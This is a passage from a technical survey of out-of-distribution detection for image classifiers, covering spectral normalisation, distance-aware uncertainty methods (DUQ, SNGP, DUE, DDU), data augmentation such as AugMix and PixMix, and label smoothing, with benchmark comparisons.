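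A detector's guarantee depends on the ratio of the two constants. Suppose every familiar test picture lies within a distance r of some training picture, and every unfamiliar one is at least D from all of them. In feature space, the distance to the nearest training picture is then at most K_U r for a familiar picture and at least K_L D for an unfamiliar one. Some threshold is certain to separate the two groups if

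D/r > K_U/K_L

A blurred dog counts as familiar, so r has to be large enough to include it.

### Power iteration and residual blocks

Spectral normalisation is the usual way to impose the constraint. The spectral norm of a weight matrix W is its largest singular value, σ, which is the largest factor by which multiplying by W can lengthen a vector. Spectral normalisation caps σ at a chosen coefficient c by replacing W with W × min(1, c/σ) during training.

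Computing σ exactly at every step would be slow, so training estimates it by power iteration:

1. Start with a random vector v of length one.
2. Compute Wv and scale it to length one, giving u.
3. Compute Wᵀu and scale it to length one, giving a new v.
4. Take |Wv| as the estimate of σ, and repeat from step 2 for a better one.

Each round turns v further towards the direction that W stretches most. If W doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, σ is 2. For a starting v of (0.71, 0.71), the estimate |Wv| is 1.58. One round turns v to (0.97, 0.24) and raises the estimate to 1.96, and a second raises it to 1.997. Weights change little from one training step to the next, so training can reuse v and run one round per step. The estimate never exceeds the true σ, so the true norm can end up slightly above c.

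Capping the norms gives only an upper bound, since a matrix of zeros satisfies any cap. The lower bound comes from residual connections, which many image networks already have. A residual block computes h + g(h), adding the output of a branch g to the block's own input. Suppose g has Lipschitz constant a, so that for two inputs a distance d apart, its outputs differ by at most ad. Adding the branch can then shrink or stretch the original distance by at most ad, which leaves it between (1 − a)d and (1 + a)d. After L such blocks,

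(1 − a)^L d ≤ output distance ≤ (1 + a)^L d

The lower bound is positive only if a is below 1. The table gives both bounds for ten blocks, with d = 1.

| a | Lower bound | Upper bound | Upper ÷ lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 2.6 | 7.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.00098 | 58 | 59,000 |
| 0.9 | 0.0000000001 | 613 | 6,100,000,000,000 |

With a = 0.9, the bounds guarantee that a detector can separate an unfamiliar picture from a familiar one only if the unfamiliar one is about six trillion times as far from the training data. This is a worst case, in which every block shrinks the distance between one pair of inputs as much as it can and stretches the distance between another pair as much as it can. A real network may preserve distances far better, but the bounds do not guarantee it. Lowering a tightens the bounds but lets each block change its input only slightly.

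Other parts of a typical network break the lower bound. Many residual networks apply a ReLU after the addition. This sets negative numbers to zero, so two inputs that differ only in values that end up negative become identical. Reducing the 3,072 pixel values of a CIFAR picture to 512 features also breaks the bound, because no continuous map into fewer dimensions can keep all inputs apart in proportion to their distance. The bound could still hold on a smaller set of inputs, such as realistic photographs. Reversible networks avoid downscaling and can guarantee the bound for all inputs, but van Amersfoort and colleagues note that these networks need considerably more memory and can be difficult to train.

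### Coefficients used in practice

A common residual branch has two weight layers with a ReLU between them. If each layer has a spectral norm of at most c, the branch has a Lipschitz constant of at most c², so the lower bound requires c to be below 1. Published experiments often use much larger values. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (Postels, Segu and colleagues, 2022) searched values from 1 to 15 and settled on 6 to 9 for the three spectrally normalised methods it tuned. *probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) used 6 in a benchmark. At c = 6, the branch constant can be as high as 36 and 1 − a is negative, so the formula no longer gives a lower bound. A cap of 6 also leaves any layer with a smaller norm unchanged.

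Batch normalisation, which rescales each channel of a layer during training, adds to the problem. In trained residual networks, van Amersfoort and colleagues found batch-normalisation layers with Lipschitz constants of up to about 12, and 95% of the channels had constants above 1. So even setting c = 0.95 for the convolutions would not keep a below 1 unless training also constrained batch normalisation.

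The coefficients may be so large partly because Postels and colleagues picked the value with the lowest loss on validation images, which came from the familiar classes. Keeping an aeroplane away from the dogs does not lower that loss, while a tight cap can make the familiar classes harder to fit. Spectral normalisation with such coefficients is a loose smoothness penalty on a residual network, and only experiments can show whether it preserves distances.

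### DUQ, SNGP, DUE and DDU

In 2020 and 2021, researchers built four detectors on this idea, each needing only one pass through one network. Postels and colleagues measured inference times of 0.35 to 0.49 milliseconds per CIFAR image for these methods, compared with 0.36 for an ordinary classifier and 5.17 for Monte Carlo dropout with ten passes. Training them took two to three times as long as usual.

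**DUQ** (deterministic uncertainty quantification) keeps a centroid ψ_c for each class and scores an input by its distance from them:

K_c(x) = exp( −|W_c h(x) − ψ_c|² / (2nσ²) )

Here W_c is a learned matrix, n is the number of dimensions of the centroid and σ is a length scale. Training pushes K_c towards 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and sets each centroid to a running average of its class's features. The model predicts the class with the highest K_c and treats an input as unfamiliar if that value is low.

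DUQ adds λ(|∇g(x)| − 1)² to the loss instead of using spectral normalisation, where g is the model's output. This penalises slopes below 1 as well as slopes above it, whereas a one-sided penalty would only push slopes down. However, the collapsed feature x₁ in the opening example has the gradient (1, 0), whose length is 1, so its penalty is zero. The penalty controls the overall steepness but does not require the network to respond to every direction. DUQ also failed to converge on CIFAR-100 in tests by Postels and colleagues, who blame noisy centroids. They chose λ = 0 when tuning on CIFAR-10, so their DUQ results there measure its output layer without a distance constraint.

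**SNGP** (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process) combines spectral normalisation with a Gaussian process in place of the last layer. A Gaussian process makes predictions from an input's similarity to the training examples and gives each prediction a variance, which grows as the input moves away from them. An exact one is too slow for large datasets, so SNGP approximates it with M random features:

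φ(h) = √(2/M) cos(Ωh + b)

The random values Ω and b stay fixed. Each logit is a weighted sum of the features φ, with variance φᵀΣφ. The inverse of Σ starts as a multiple of the identity matrix, and each training example adds a multiple of its own φφᵀ. The variance therefore stays high in feature directions that are rare among the training examples.

With M fixed, a very large training set can reduce the variance even where there are no data. In the extreme case, if the only feature equals 1 for every input, n examples of equal weight could reduce the variance to 1/(1 + n) everywhere. Van Amersfoort and colleagues fitted SNGP to a curve with a gap in its training data. With 1,000 examples, the model was very uncertain in the gap, but with a million it was as certain there as near the data.

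Their alternative, DUE (deterministic uncertainty estimation), summarises the training set with a few learned reference points, called inducing points. Ten inducing points were enough for CIFAR-10. DUE's uncertainty in the gap stayed similar for both sizes of training set. DUE also extends spectral normalisation to the batch-normalisation layers.

Training a network and a Gaussian process together can encourage collapse, so DUE needs a constraint. The loss includes the log determinant of the matrix of similarities between training examples. Ignoring observation noise, the determinant for two examples with similarity k is 1 − k². Its logarithm is −0.29 at k = 0.5 and −3.9 at k = 0.99, so training can lower this part of the loss by moving the two examples' features closer together.

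In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (**DDU**), Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) drop the special output layer and train an ordinary softmax classifier with residual connections and spectral normalisation. After training, they fit a Gaussian distribution to the features of each class and reject inputs whose features have low density. This is close to the Mahalanobis detector described earlier, but each class has its own covariance matrix and training constrains the features.

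Mukhoti and colleagues compared most of these methods on CIFAR-10 with a large residual network (a Wide ResNet), averaging over 25 runs. The last three columns give AUROC.

| Method | Accuracy | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 96.0% | 94.4% | 89.4% | 88.4% |
| DUQ | 94.6% | 93.7% | 85.9% | 86.8% |
| SNGP | 96.0% | 94.0% | 91.1% | 90.0% |
| DDU | 96.0% | 97.9% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
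| Ensemble of five | 96.6% | 97.7% | 92.1% | 90.1% |

DDU beat softmax entropy by 2 to 3.5 points without losing accuracy, and it nearly matched or outperformed the ensemble. SNGP helped on the two sets of object images but not on house numbers. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution data, SNGP was worse than softmax entropy at detecting Tiny ImageNet (78.9% against 81.5%), while DDU reached 83.1%.

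A density score also distinguishes ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones. A smudged digit that could be a 4 or a 9 belongs to a known class, yet its softmax entropy is high. DUQ has the same problem, because an ambiguous picture falls between two centroids and seems far from both. Mukhoti and colleagues trained networks on handwritten digits that included many ambiguous ones and tested them on pictures of clothing. Softmax entropy did not separate the clothing from the digits, but the feature densities of a spectrally normalised ResNet-18 did. The densities overlapped in two older networks, LeNet and VGG-16, which have no residual connections.

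### Whether the constraint causes the gains

These early comparisons changed several things at once. DDU differs from the softmax baseline in both its training and its detector score. In the tests of DUE, AUROC for detecting SVHN rose from 0.876 without the distance constraint to 0.958 with it, and for another Gaussian-process method it rose from 0.498 to 0.959. But the constrained models also used a Wide ResNet instead of VGG-19, so the improvement could have come from the change of network.

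Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann (2023), in *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods*, separated the effects of residual connections and a Lipschitz limit by comparing networks with neither, with residual connections alone, and with both. They tested DUE and a density-based method. Using both reduced feature collapse, but they attribute most of the reduction to the residual connections. The combination could improve out-of-distribution detection on simple tasks such as handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, but gave no significant gain on CIFAR-100 or on medical images of tissue. It also lowered accuracy on shifted inputs. Most current image classifiers already have residual connections, so spectral normalisation adds less to them.

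Postels and colleagues tested whether the strength of the distance constraint affects the quality of the uncertainty estimates. They trained networks on handwritten digits with different constraint strengths and rotated the test digits by up to 180 degrees. They found no clear benefit from stronger constraints, and they report similar results for detecting unfamiliar inputs. This evidence is weaker than it looks because they describe the network as a plain stack of three hidden layers and mention no residual connections. Without those, spectral normalisation cannot enforce a lower bound at any strength.

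Their CIFAR-10 results also show that the gains can be fragile. DDU's AUROC was 0.638 on CIFAR-100 and 0.663 on SVHN, compared with 0.979 on SVHN in the original paper. SNGP did better, with 0.861 on CIFAR-100 and 0.925 on SVHN. The classifiers were less accurate than those of Mukhoti and colleagues (88% against 96% for DDU), so differences in training probably account for part of the gap with the original paper.

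In a more recent benchmark, from November 2026, Hofman and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with three runs per method. The table gives AUROC.

| Method | CIFAR-10, near-OOD | CIFAR-10, far-OOD | ImageNet, near-OOD | ImageNet, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.872 | 0.912 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| DUQ | 0.857 | 0.902 | – | – |
| SNGP | 0.847 | 0.884 | 0.752 | 0.767 |
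| DDU | 0.899 | 0.935 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.901 | 0.928 | 0.783 | 0.820 |

SNGP was worse than the plain network in all four columns. DDU kept its advantage on CIFAR-10 but lost almost ten points on ImageNet's near-OOD sets, where the original Mahalanobis detector also did badly. The ImageNet models started from pretrained weights, so the constraint was applied only during fine-tuning, which may have been too late to shape the features. This does not explain SNGP's results on CIFAR-10, where training started from scratch.

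These figures are hard to reconcile with SNGP's current reputation. The July 2026 review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* calls it one of the strongest single-model methods and equal to an ensemble in detection. *Uncertainty-Aware Image Classification In Biomedical Imaging Using Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Processes* (2026) also reports good separation after training on white blood cells or on amyloid plaques. But its unfamiliar images came from other datasets, so differences in source may have made them easier to detect.

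The best evidence that distance preservation itself can help comes from tabular data. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) generated artificial targets for the inputs of 13 real datasets, so that they knew how uncertain a model should be at each point. They trained eight kinds of neural-network method in three ways: normally, with spectral normalisation, and with unusually strong weight decay. They measured distance preservation as the rank correlation between input distances and feature distances among the closest quarter of input pairs.

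Spectral normalisation raised this correlation by 0.21 on average, while weight decay left it almost unchanged. In the four methods that estimate uncertainty from a single network's features, spectral normalisation also raised the rank correlation between estimated uncertainty and true expected error by 0.10 to 0.11, and weight decay raised it by at most about half as much. Better distance preservation statistically accounted for the improvement in tracking one component of the uncertainty in two of these methods, both based on a Laplace approximation, but not in the other two. Ensembles and dropout did not improve, since their uncertainty comes from disagreement between predictions. Deeper networks preserved distances less well and gained more from spectral normalisation, as expected if each layer can discard some information.

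### Detection without the constraint

If successive layers discard information, a detector could use features from a layer before too much is lost. Jimenez and Katzfuss (2025), in *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks*, do this with a network that is already trained. For each layer, they compute the share of the features' total variance that lies within classes and the accuracy of a classifier that assigns each picture to the nearest class mean.

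They then choose the most accurate layer whose within-class share is above 0.2. If the share and accuracy were 0.4 and 80% at one layer, 0.25 and 90% at the next, and 0.05 and 95% at the last, they would choose the second. They compress the chosen layer's output and fit a Gaussian process or class densities to it. The within-class share measures neural collapse, which is how tightly the training features of each class cluster, so it is only a proxy for what happens to unfamiliar inputs.

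Jimenez and Katzfuss report out-of-distribution detection that matches or exceeds methods that retrain with spectral normalisation. Their approach also works on VGG-16, which has no residual connections. This suggests that earlier layers can keep information that is lost when the last layers collapse, so retraining the whole network may be unnecessary for detection. However, the method is applied after training and does not improve tolerance to small input shifts.

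Zhang, Das and Kumar (2024), in *Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods*, go further and argue that small Lipschitz constants make collapse worse. For Gaussian inputs with variance σ² and a function f with Lipschitz constant τ, a standard theorem gives

P( |f(x) − E f(x)| > s ) ≤ 2 exp( −s²/(2τ²σ²) )

A smaller τ therefore concentrates the outputs around their mean. This alone does not harm a detector. For example, halving every feature also halves τ but leaves relative distances unchanged, and halving the threshold restores the original decisions. Their replacement describes each picture by its similarity to a set of trainable reference vectors. They offer a proposition as proof that this preserves distances, but it gives only an upper bound, so it does not rule out collapse.

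### Pixel distance

Spectral normalisation works with Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared differences between pixel values. This is a poor measure of how different two photographs are. Brightening every value of a CIFAR picture by 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves it by 0.1 × √3072 = 5.5. Changing a 5 × 5-pixel patch by 0.5 in all three colours moves it by only 0.5 × √75 = 4.3, even if the patch contains the detail that distinguishes one species of bird from another. A lower bound on feature distance would make the network respond to the brightening at least as strongly as it must respond to the patch.

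Postels and colleagues suggest this is why stronger constraints did not reliably help. Van Amersfoort and colleagues also acknowledge that distances between images are less meaningful in input space, and give this as a reason for measuring them in feature space. However, their constraint still loosely ties distances in feature space to those in input space.

Preserving irrelevant differences between inputs can directly reduce tolerance to shifts. Charpentier and colleagues trained networks on ordinary handwritten digits and tested them on coloured ones. The constraint made the features retain the irrelevant colour, and accuracy on the coloured digits fell. Retaining colour would, however, help a network reject an unfamiliar object that differed from the training classes mainly in colour.

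Distance-based scores can also flag shifted inputs that the classifier still labels correctly. Postels and colleagues measured how well each score separated wrong predictions from right ones on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The AUROC was 0.673 for DDU, 0.782 for softmax entropy and 0.833 for SNGP, whose score comes from its predictions. When the models labelled every pixel of simulated driving scenes with changing light and weather, DDU's AUROC fell to 0.467, while softmax entropy's rose to 0.854. DDU's feature density measures how unusual a scene is, and an unusual scene may still be easy to label.

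Even where input distance is meaningful, it may not be enough to detect out-of-distribution inputs. Wizgall and colleagues trained models on eleven chemical measurements of white wines and tested whether the models' uncertainty could pick out red wines. Mahalanobis distance computed directly on the inputs reached an AUROC of 0.982, and no model exceeded it. They then kept only red and white wines at matching distances from the training data. SNGP fell to 0.547 and an ensemble to 0.666, although a classifier trained to tell the two kinds apart reached 0.954. The remaining red wines had unusual combinations of measurements but were no farther from the training data than the white wines. This was a single dataset with only 134 wines of each kind after matching. The same difficulty could arise with near-OOD images, which may be no farther from the training images in pixel distance than a blurred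 photograph of a familiar object.

Jimenez and Katzfuss write the bi-Lipschitz constraint with a different distance, which is above zero only if two inputs differ in meaning. This distance would be zero between a dark and a bright photograph of the same dog, but above zero between either photograph and the aeroplane. Nobody has a formula for it, and capping the size of the weights does not determine which changes in a picture matter.

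## Data augmentation

Data augmentation lets a trainer specify by example which changes to a picture shouldn't affect its label. The trainer alters each training picture, for instance by rotating it a few degrees, and keeps the label the same. A network trained to give many versions of a dog picture the same label can lower its loss by relying on what those versions have in common.

Augmentation penalises the network's slope only along the chosen changes, while input noise penalises it in every direction. For example, augmentation might randomly brighten or darken each picture by adding the same amount to every pixel, with mean zero and variance σ². For a linear output w·x with squared loss, this adds σ²(w₁ + w₂ + …)² to the average loss. Independent noise of the same variance on each pixel adds σ²(w₁² + w₂² + …). With two pixels and weights of 1 and −1, the brightness penalty is zero and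 the noise penalty is 2σ². The output can therefore be unaffected by overall brightness while staying fully sensitive to the contrast between the two pixels. The lower bound on feature distances in the previous section would rule out such insensitivity to brightness.

Data augmentation must not change an input's correct label. *AugMix* (Hendrycks, Cubuk and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a bird that looks like another species when its colours are changed.

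### AugMix

Since training on one kind of distortion may not prepare a network for others, AugMix generates a wide variety of alterations, but it keeps each result close to the original. It makes an altered picture in four steps:

1. Pick three operations at random from a list that includes rotating, shifting and posterising (reducing the number of colour levels). Apply the first, the first two or all three to the original picture.
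2. Repeat step 1 with new random choices until there are three altered pictures.
3. Draw three random weights that add up to one, and use them to average the altered pictures pixel by pixel.
4. Draw a random number m between 0 and 1, and add m times the original to (1 − m) times the average.

Suppose a pixel has the value 0.5 in the original and 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9 in the three altered pictures. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average of the altered values is 0.46. Blending this with the original at m = 0.4 gives 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.46 = 0.476. Long chains of operations can make a picture unrealistic, and the averaging and blending limit this.

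Training makes two such pictures from each original and runs all three through the network, which gives three sets of class probabilities: p₀ for the original, and p₁ and p₂ for the altered versions. The loss for a picture with label y is

Loss = −log p₀(y) + λ JS(p₀, p₁, p₂)

JS(p₀, p₁, p₂) = ⅓ [ KL(p₀‖M) + KL(p₁‖M) + KL(p₂‖M) ], with M = (p₀ + p₁ + p₂)/3

KL(p‖M) is the sum over classes of p log(p/M), which measures how far p is from the average prediction M. JS is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when the three predictions agree, and λ sets the strength of the JS penalty. Suppose a network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 for the original and for the first altered version. JS is 0.009 if the network gives 0.8 for the second altered version, and 0.19 if it gives 0.3. JS can't exceed log 3, about 1.1, which limits the penalty from a badly distorted picture.

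Only the original picture has a cross-entropy term, so the altered ones affect training through the consistency penalty alone.

Hendrycks and colleagues built AugMix without operations that resemble the test corruptions, such as blur, noise and changes of brightness or contrast. AugMix cut the average error of four types of network on CIFAR-10-C from 29.0% to 12.5%, while clean error stayed near 5%. Adversarial training reduced the corrupted-image error only to 27.2% and raised clean error to 17.3%. On ImageNet, AugMix lowered a ResNet-50's mean corruption error from 80.6 to 68.4 and its clean error from 23.9% to 22.4%.

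The researchers also tested the parts of AugMix separately on a Wide ResNet:

| Training | CIFAR-10-C error | CIFAR-100-C error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 26.9% | 53.3% |
| Random chains of operations | 17.0% | 43.6% |
| Random chains and consistency penalty | 14.7% | 40.8% |
| Random chains and mixing | 13.1% | 39.8% |
| Full AugMix | 11.2% | 35.9% |

Random chains alone gave more than half of the improvement on both datasets. Mixing and the consistency penalty each helped further, and they worked best together.

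### RandAugment, StyleAugment, DeepAugment and PixMix

*RandAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2019) applies N operations chosen at random from a list of 14, all at one shared strength M, so there are only two numbers to tune. Cubuk and colleagues designed it for clean accuracy, which rose from 76.3% to 77.6% for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The best strength increased with the size of the network and of the training set. The list includes brightness and contrast changes, which also appear in ImageNet-C, so ImageNet-C doesn't fully test how well a network trained with RandAugment tolerates new corruptions.

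*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method that OpenOOD calls StyleAugment. The method repaints each training picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which replaces the textures but mostly preserves the shapes. Training on plain and repainted pictures together cut a ResNet-50's mean corruption error from 76.7 to 69.3, but clean accuracy fell from 76.1% to 74.6%.

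DeepAugment passes each picture through a randomly damaged image-to-image network, such as one built for image compression. The damage can include setting some weights to zero or reversing their signs. The output usually still shows the same object, with unusual distortions. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) introduced the method in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, along with ImageNet-R, the test set of familiar objects in other visual styles. DeepAugment reduced a ResNet-50's error on ImageNet-R from 63.9% to 57.8%, or to 53.2% when combined with AugMix.

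*PixMix* (Hendrycks, Zou et al., 2021) blends training pictures with fractals and with feature visualisations, which are synthetic images that strongly activate particular neurons. Each picture goes through up to four rounds of mixing, each of which adds or multiplies in either one of these patterns or an altered copy of the original picture. The label stays the same, so the network has to recognise a bird, for example, through a fractal overlay.

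The PixMix experiments compared three of these methods on a ResNet-50 and omitted AugMix's consistency penalty to save memory. Lower values are better in every column.

| Training | Clean error | Mean corruption error | ImageNet-R error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 23.9% | 78.2 | 63.8% |
| AugMix, no consistency penalty | 22.8% | 71.0 | 61.7% |
| StyleAugment | 25.4% | 70.9 | 58.5% |
| PixMix | 22.6% | 65.8 | 60.1% |

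The standard ResNet-50 scored 76.7, 78.2 and 80.6 in different papers, so a few points of difference between papers mean little.

### Other shifts and recent results

Gains on artificial corruptions carry over to some natural shifts. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on 1,000 naturally blurry photographs. Augmentation did little for a change of country, however, because distorting pictures of North American shopfronts doesn't make them look like French ones. Networks trained on North American shopfronts had an error rate of about 27% on North American shopfronts and 57% on French ones. AugMix lowered the French error rate only to 55%, and DeepAugment raised it to 59%.

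*ImageNet-D* (2024) found a similar limit with objects generated by diffusion models. DeepAugment improved mean corruption error by 11.4 points but lowered accuracy on the generated objects from 10.2% to 9.4%.

*Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes augmentation as still one of the main approaches to handling corrupted images, and lists successors to AugMix that mix styles, spatial distortions or image frequencies. *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Regmi and colleagues, 2025) combined style transfer with synthetic training images and reached 93.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C and 74.9% on CIFAR-100-C. PixMix reached 90.5% and 69.5% in its original tests, but the training set-ups differ, so the added images may not explain the whole difference. The combination of style transfer and synthetic images worked with some standard augmentations but not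 with others.

Few of these papers also test how well models reject out-of-distribution inputs. *Informed Mixing* (2025) does, and introduces GradMix, which estimates how much each part of an image contributes to a prediction and uses those estimates to guide how it mixes training images. With GradMix, accuracy fell less under most types of corruption, and a CIFAR-10 classifier detected CIFAR-100 and SVHN images as out-of-distribution about as well as with earlier methods, or better.

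### Detection with MSP and ASH

The most useful comparison for rejection comes from OpenOOD v1.5, in which Zhang and colleagues paired augmented networks with several detectors. One was ASH, which Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues introduced in *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022). ASH sets most of an input's late-layer features to zero, rescales the largest ones and then computes the energy score. The table gives AUROC for ResNet-50s on ImageNet-1K.

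| Training | MSP, near-OOD | MSP, far-OOD | ASH, near-OOD | ASH, far-OOD | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.02% | 85.23% | 78.17% | 95.74% | 76.18% |
| StyleAugment | 75.78% | 85.73% | 78.21% | 94.90% | 74.68% |
| RandAugment | 76.60% | 85.27% | 79.81% | 95.01% | 76.90% |
| AugMix | 77.49% | 86.67% | 82.16% | 96.05% | 77.63% |
| DeepAugment | 76.67% | 86.26% | 79.14% | 93.90% | 76.77% |
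| PixMix | 76.86% | 85.63% | 78.92% | 92.17% | 77.44% |

AugMix improved all four detection figures, and its 4.0-point gain on near-OOD inputs with ASH is the largest in the table. The other four methods lowered far-OOD detection with ASH, by up to 3.6 points (PixMix), though they raised it slightly with MSP.

Results were worse on ImageNet-200, a 200-class version of ImageNet on which Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18s. StyleAugment lowered MSP's AUROC from 83.3% to 81.0% on near-OOD inputs and from 90.1% to 88.4% on far-OOD inputs. Of the five methods, only AugMix improved near-OOD detection, by only 0.2 points with MSP and 0.5 with ASH. PixMix raised ASH's far-OOD AUROC from 93.9% to 95.0%, although it had lowered it on ImageNet-1K.

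Training length may explain part of AugMix's lead. The ImageNet-1K results come from one network per method, and Zhang and colleagues used the original developers' networks where possible. In the AugMix paper, the ImageNet network was trained for 180 passes over the data. Longer training alone also improved near-OOD detection in the ISH experiment. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026), a larger comparison of 56 ResNet-50s, also found that results depend on how the training method and detector are paired.

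Zhang and colleagues also ran the full-spectrum test on the ImageNet-1K networks. With MSP, all five methods improved near-OOD detection, and DeepAugment improved it the most, from 60.8% to 63.5%. DeepAugment had gained only 0.7 points in the standard test, so much of its improvement here probably came from scoring shifted familiar pictures as more familiar.

The best near-OOD result in this test came from AugMix with SHE, a detector that compares an input's features with a stored pattern for each class. AugMix raised AUROC from 61.2% to 69.7% and average classification accuracy on familiar pictures, including shifted ones, from 54.4% to 57.5%, so it can help with both aims at once. SHE's far-OOD AUROC hardly changed under AugMix but fell from 83.0% to 76.7% under RandAugment and to 77.0% under PixMix.

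### Surface detail and unfamiliar classes

The same training can improve rejection of one unfamiliar object and harm rejection of another. Suppose a classifier has been trained on horses but not on zebras or sofas. It represents each picture by its shape s and surface texture t, and uses the horse logit as its familiarity score. Ordinary training gives a logit of 2s + 2t. Augmentation that randomises texture makes t useless for classification, so training shifts its weight to s and the logit becomes 4s.

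| Input | s | t | Score before, 2s + 2t | Score after, 4s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear horse | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Blurred horse | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Sofa in brown hide | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Zebra | 1 | −1 | 0 | 4 |

Before augmentation, a blurred horse and a sofa have the same score, so no threshold can accept the horse and reject the sofa. After augmentation, the detector can separate them, but it can no longer distinguish a zebra from a horse, because only the stripes mark the zebra as unfamiliar and the network has learned to ignore them.

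Experiments support the idea that augmentation reduces reliance on surface detail. Geirhos and colleagues made pictures with conflicting cues, such as a cat's shape with an elephant's skin. When the answer matched one of the two cues, a standard ResNet-50 chose the shape 22% of the time, and people chose it 96% of the time. Training only on repainted pictures raised the network's share of shape answers to 81%. In the AugMix experiments, adding fine repeating patterns to CIFAR-10 pictures pushed a standard network's error above 80%, but a network trained with AugMix was much less sensitive to them.

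Recent papers dispute how strongly ordinary networks depend on texture. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) used a revised test and measured a texture reliance of 0.49 for a ResNet-50, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict test. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) argues that these networks rely mainly on local shape. The gains on corrupted pictures don't depend on texture bias being the explanation.

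Zhang and colleagues suggest, as "one potential explanation", that augmented networks are better at rejecting unfamiliar pictures because they respond less to misleading surface details. This is conjecture, because they measured detection and accuracy but not which details their networks used. StyleAugment fits the explanation poorly, since it targets texture most directly but gave almost no benefit with MSP or ASH on ImageNet-1K.

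The explanation of how augmentation does harm is equally untested. Far-OOD detection with ASH got worse under PixMix, perhaps because the model learned to ignore patterns that mark some pictures as unfamiliar. One of the far-OOD sets does consist of textures, which fits this explanation. But detection with MSP improved slightly on the same sets, so PixMix may instead have changed the features in a way that doesn't suit ASH.

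In the original PixMix experiments, by contrast, PixMix improved the rejection of unfamiliar inputs. It raised average AUROC from 91.9% to 97.0% on CIFAR-10, from 77.7% to 89.3% on CIFAR-100 and from 79.7% to 85.7% on ImageNet. The unfamiliar inputs were noise, blobs, textures, house numbers and scenes, most of them very different from the training classes. AugMix without its consistency penalty raised average AUROC from 77.7% to 84.9% on CIFAR-100 but lowered it from 91.9% to 89.2% on CIFAR-10. The alterations and unfamiliar inputs were the same for both datasets, so the effect on rejection also depends on the classes the network has to learn.

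## Softened labels and normalised logits

Augmentation changes the pictures but keeps their labels. Several other common methods change the labels or how the logits enter the loss. Ordinary training sets a target of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. No finite logits can reach this target, so the logits keep growing during training. Label smoothing replaces it with a target the network can reach. Mixup and CutMix combine two pictures and their labels, and LogitNorm stops the length of the logit vector from affecting the loss.

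All these methods tend to make predictions less extreme, but that alone doesn't improve rejection. AUROC depends only on how a detector ranks inputs, so reducing confidence helps only if confidence falls more for unfamiliar inputs than for familiar ones.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing takes a share α of the probability and spreads it evenly over all K classes. The target for class k becomes

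q_k = (1 − α) y_k + α/K

where y_k is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. With 10 classes and α = 0.1, the targets are 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. Softmax produces exactly these probabilities when the correct logit exceeds every other logit by ln(0.91/0.01) = ln 91, or about 4.5. A larger gap raises the loss. With 1,000 classes and the same α, the ideal gap is ln 9,001, or about 9.1, so the limit is looser when there are more classes.

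Lee and Cheon (2020), in *Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks*, trained Wide ResNets on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with different amounts of smoothing. Smoothing worsened detection of unfamiliar datasets at every strength they tried, and more so at higher strengths. On SVHN and CIFAR-10, AUROC fell sharply once the smoothing strength α passed the value that gave the best calibration. At that value, smoothing improved accuracy on clean images. They did not measure accuracy under covariate shift.

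Lee and Cheon explain the damage by splitting the loss into two parts:

Loss = (1 − α) H(y, p) + α H(u, p)

H is cross-entropy, p is the network's prediction and u gives every class the same probability. The second term pushes the prediction towards u. Label smoothing applies this term to familiar pictures, while outlier exposure, which the next section covers, applies it to unfamiliar ones so that a detector can recognise them by their uncertain predictions.

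This explanation is incomplete. If smoothing only turned every maximum probability p into 0.9p + 0.01, neither the ranking nor AUROC would change. Smoothing must therefore affect familiar and unfamiliar pictures differently. Perhaps it stops the logit gap of familiar pictures from growing much beyond 4.5, while nothing in the loss lowers the gap of unfamiliar pictures by a matching amount.

Soft labels do not always harm detection. In knowledge distillation, a "student" network learns from the class probabilities that a trained "teacher" network gives for each picture. A teacher might give a picture of a dog 0.08 for "cat" and 0.001 for "truck", whereas label smoothing gives both classes the same target. Lee and Cheon found that students detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as their teachers did. They fine-tuned one teacher with outlier exposure on Tiny ImageNet, which included training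 on unfamiliar pictures, but trained its student only on familiar pictures with the teacher's labels. The student's AUROC was 94.5% on SVHN and 91.0% on MNIST, compared with 94.2% and 84.3% for the teacher.

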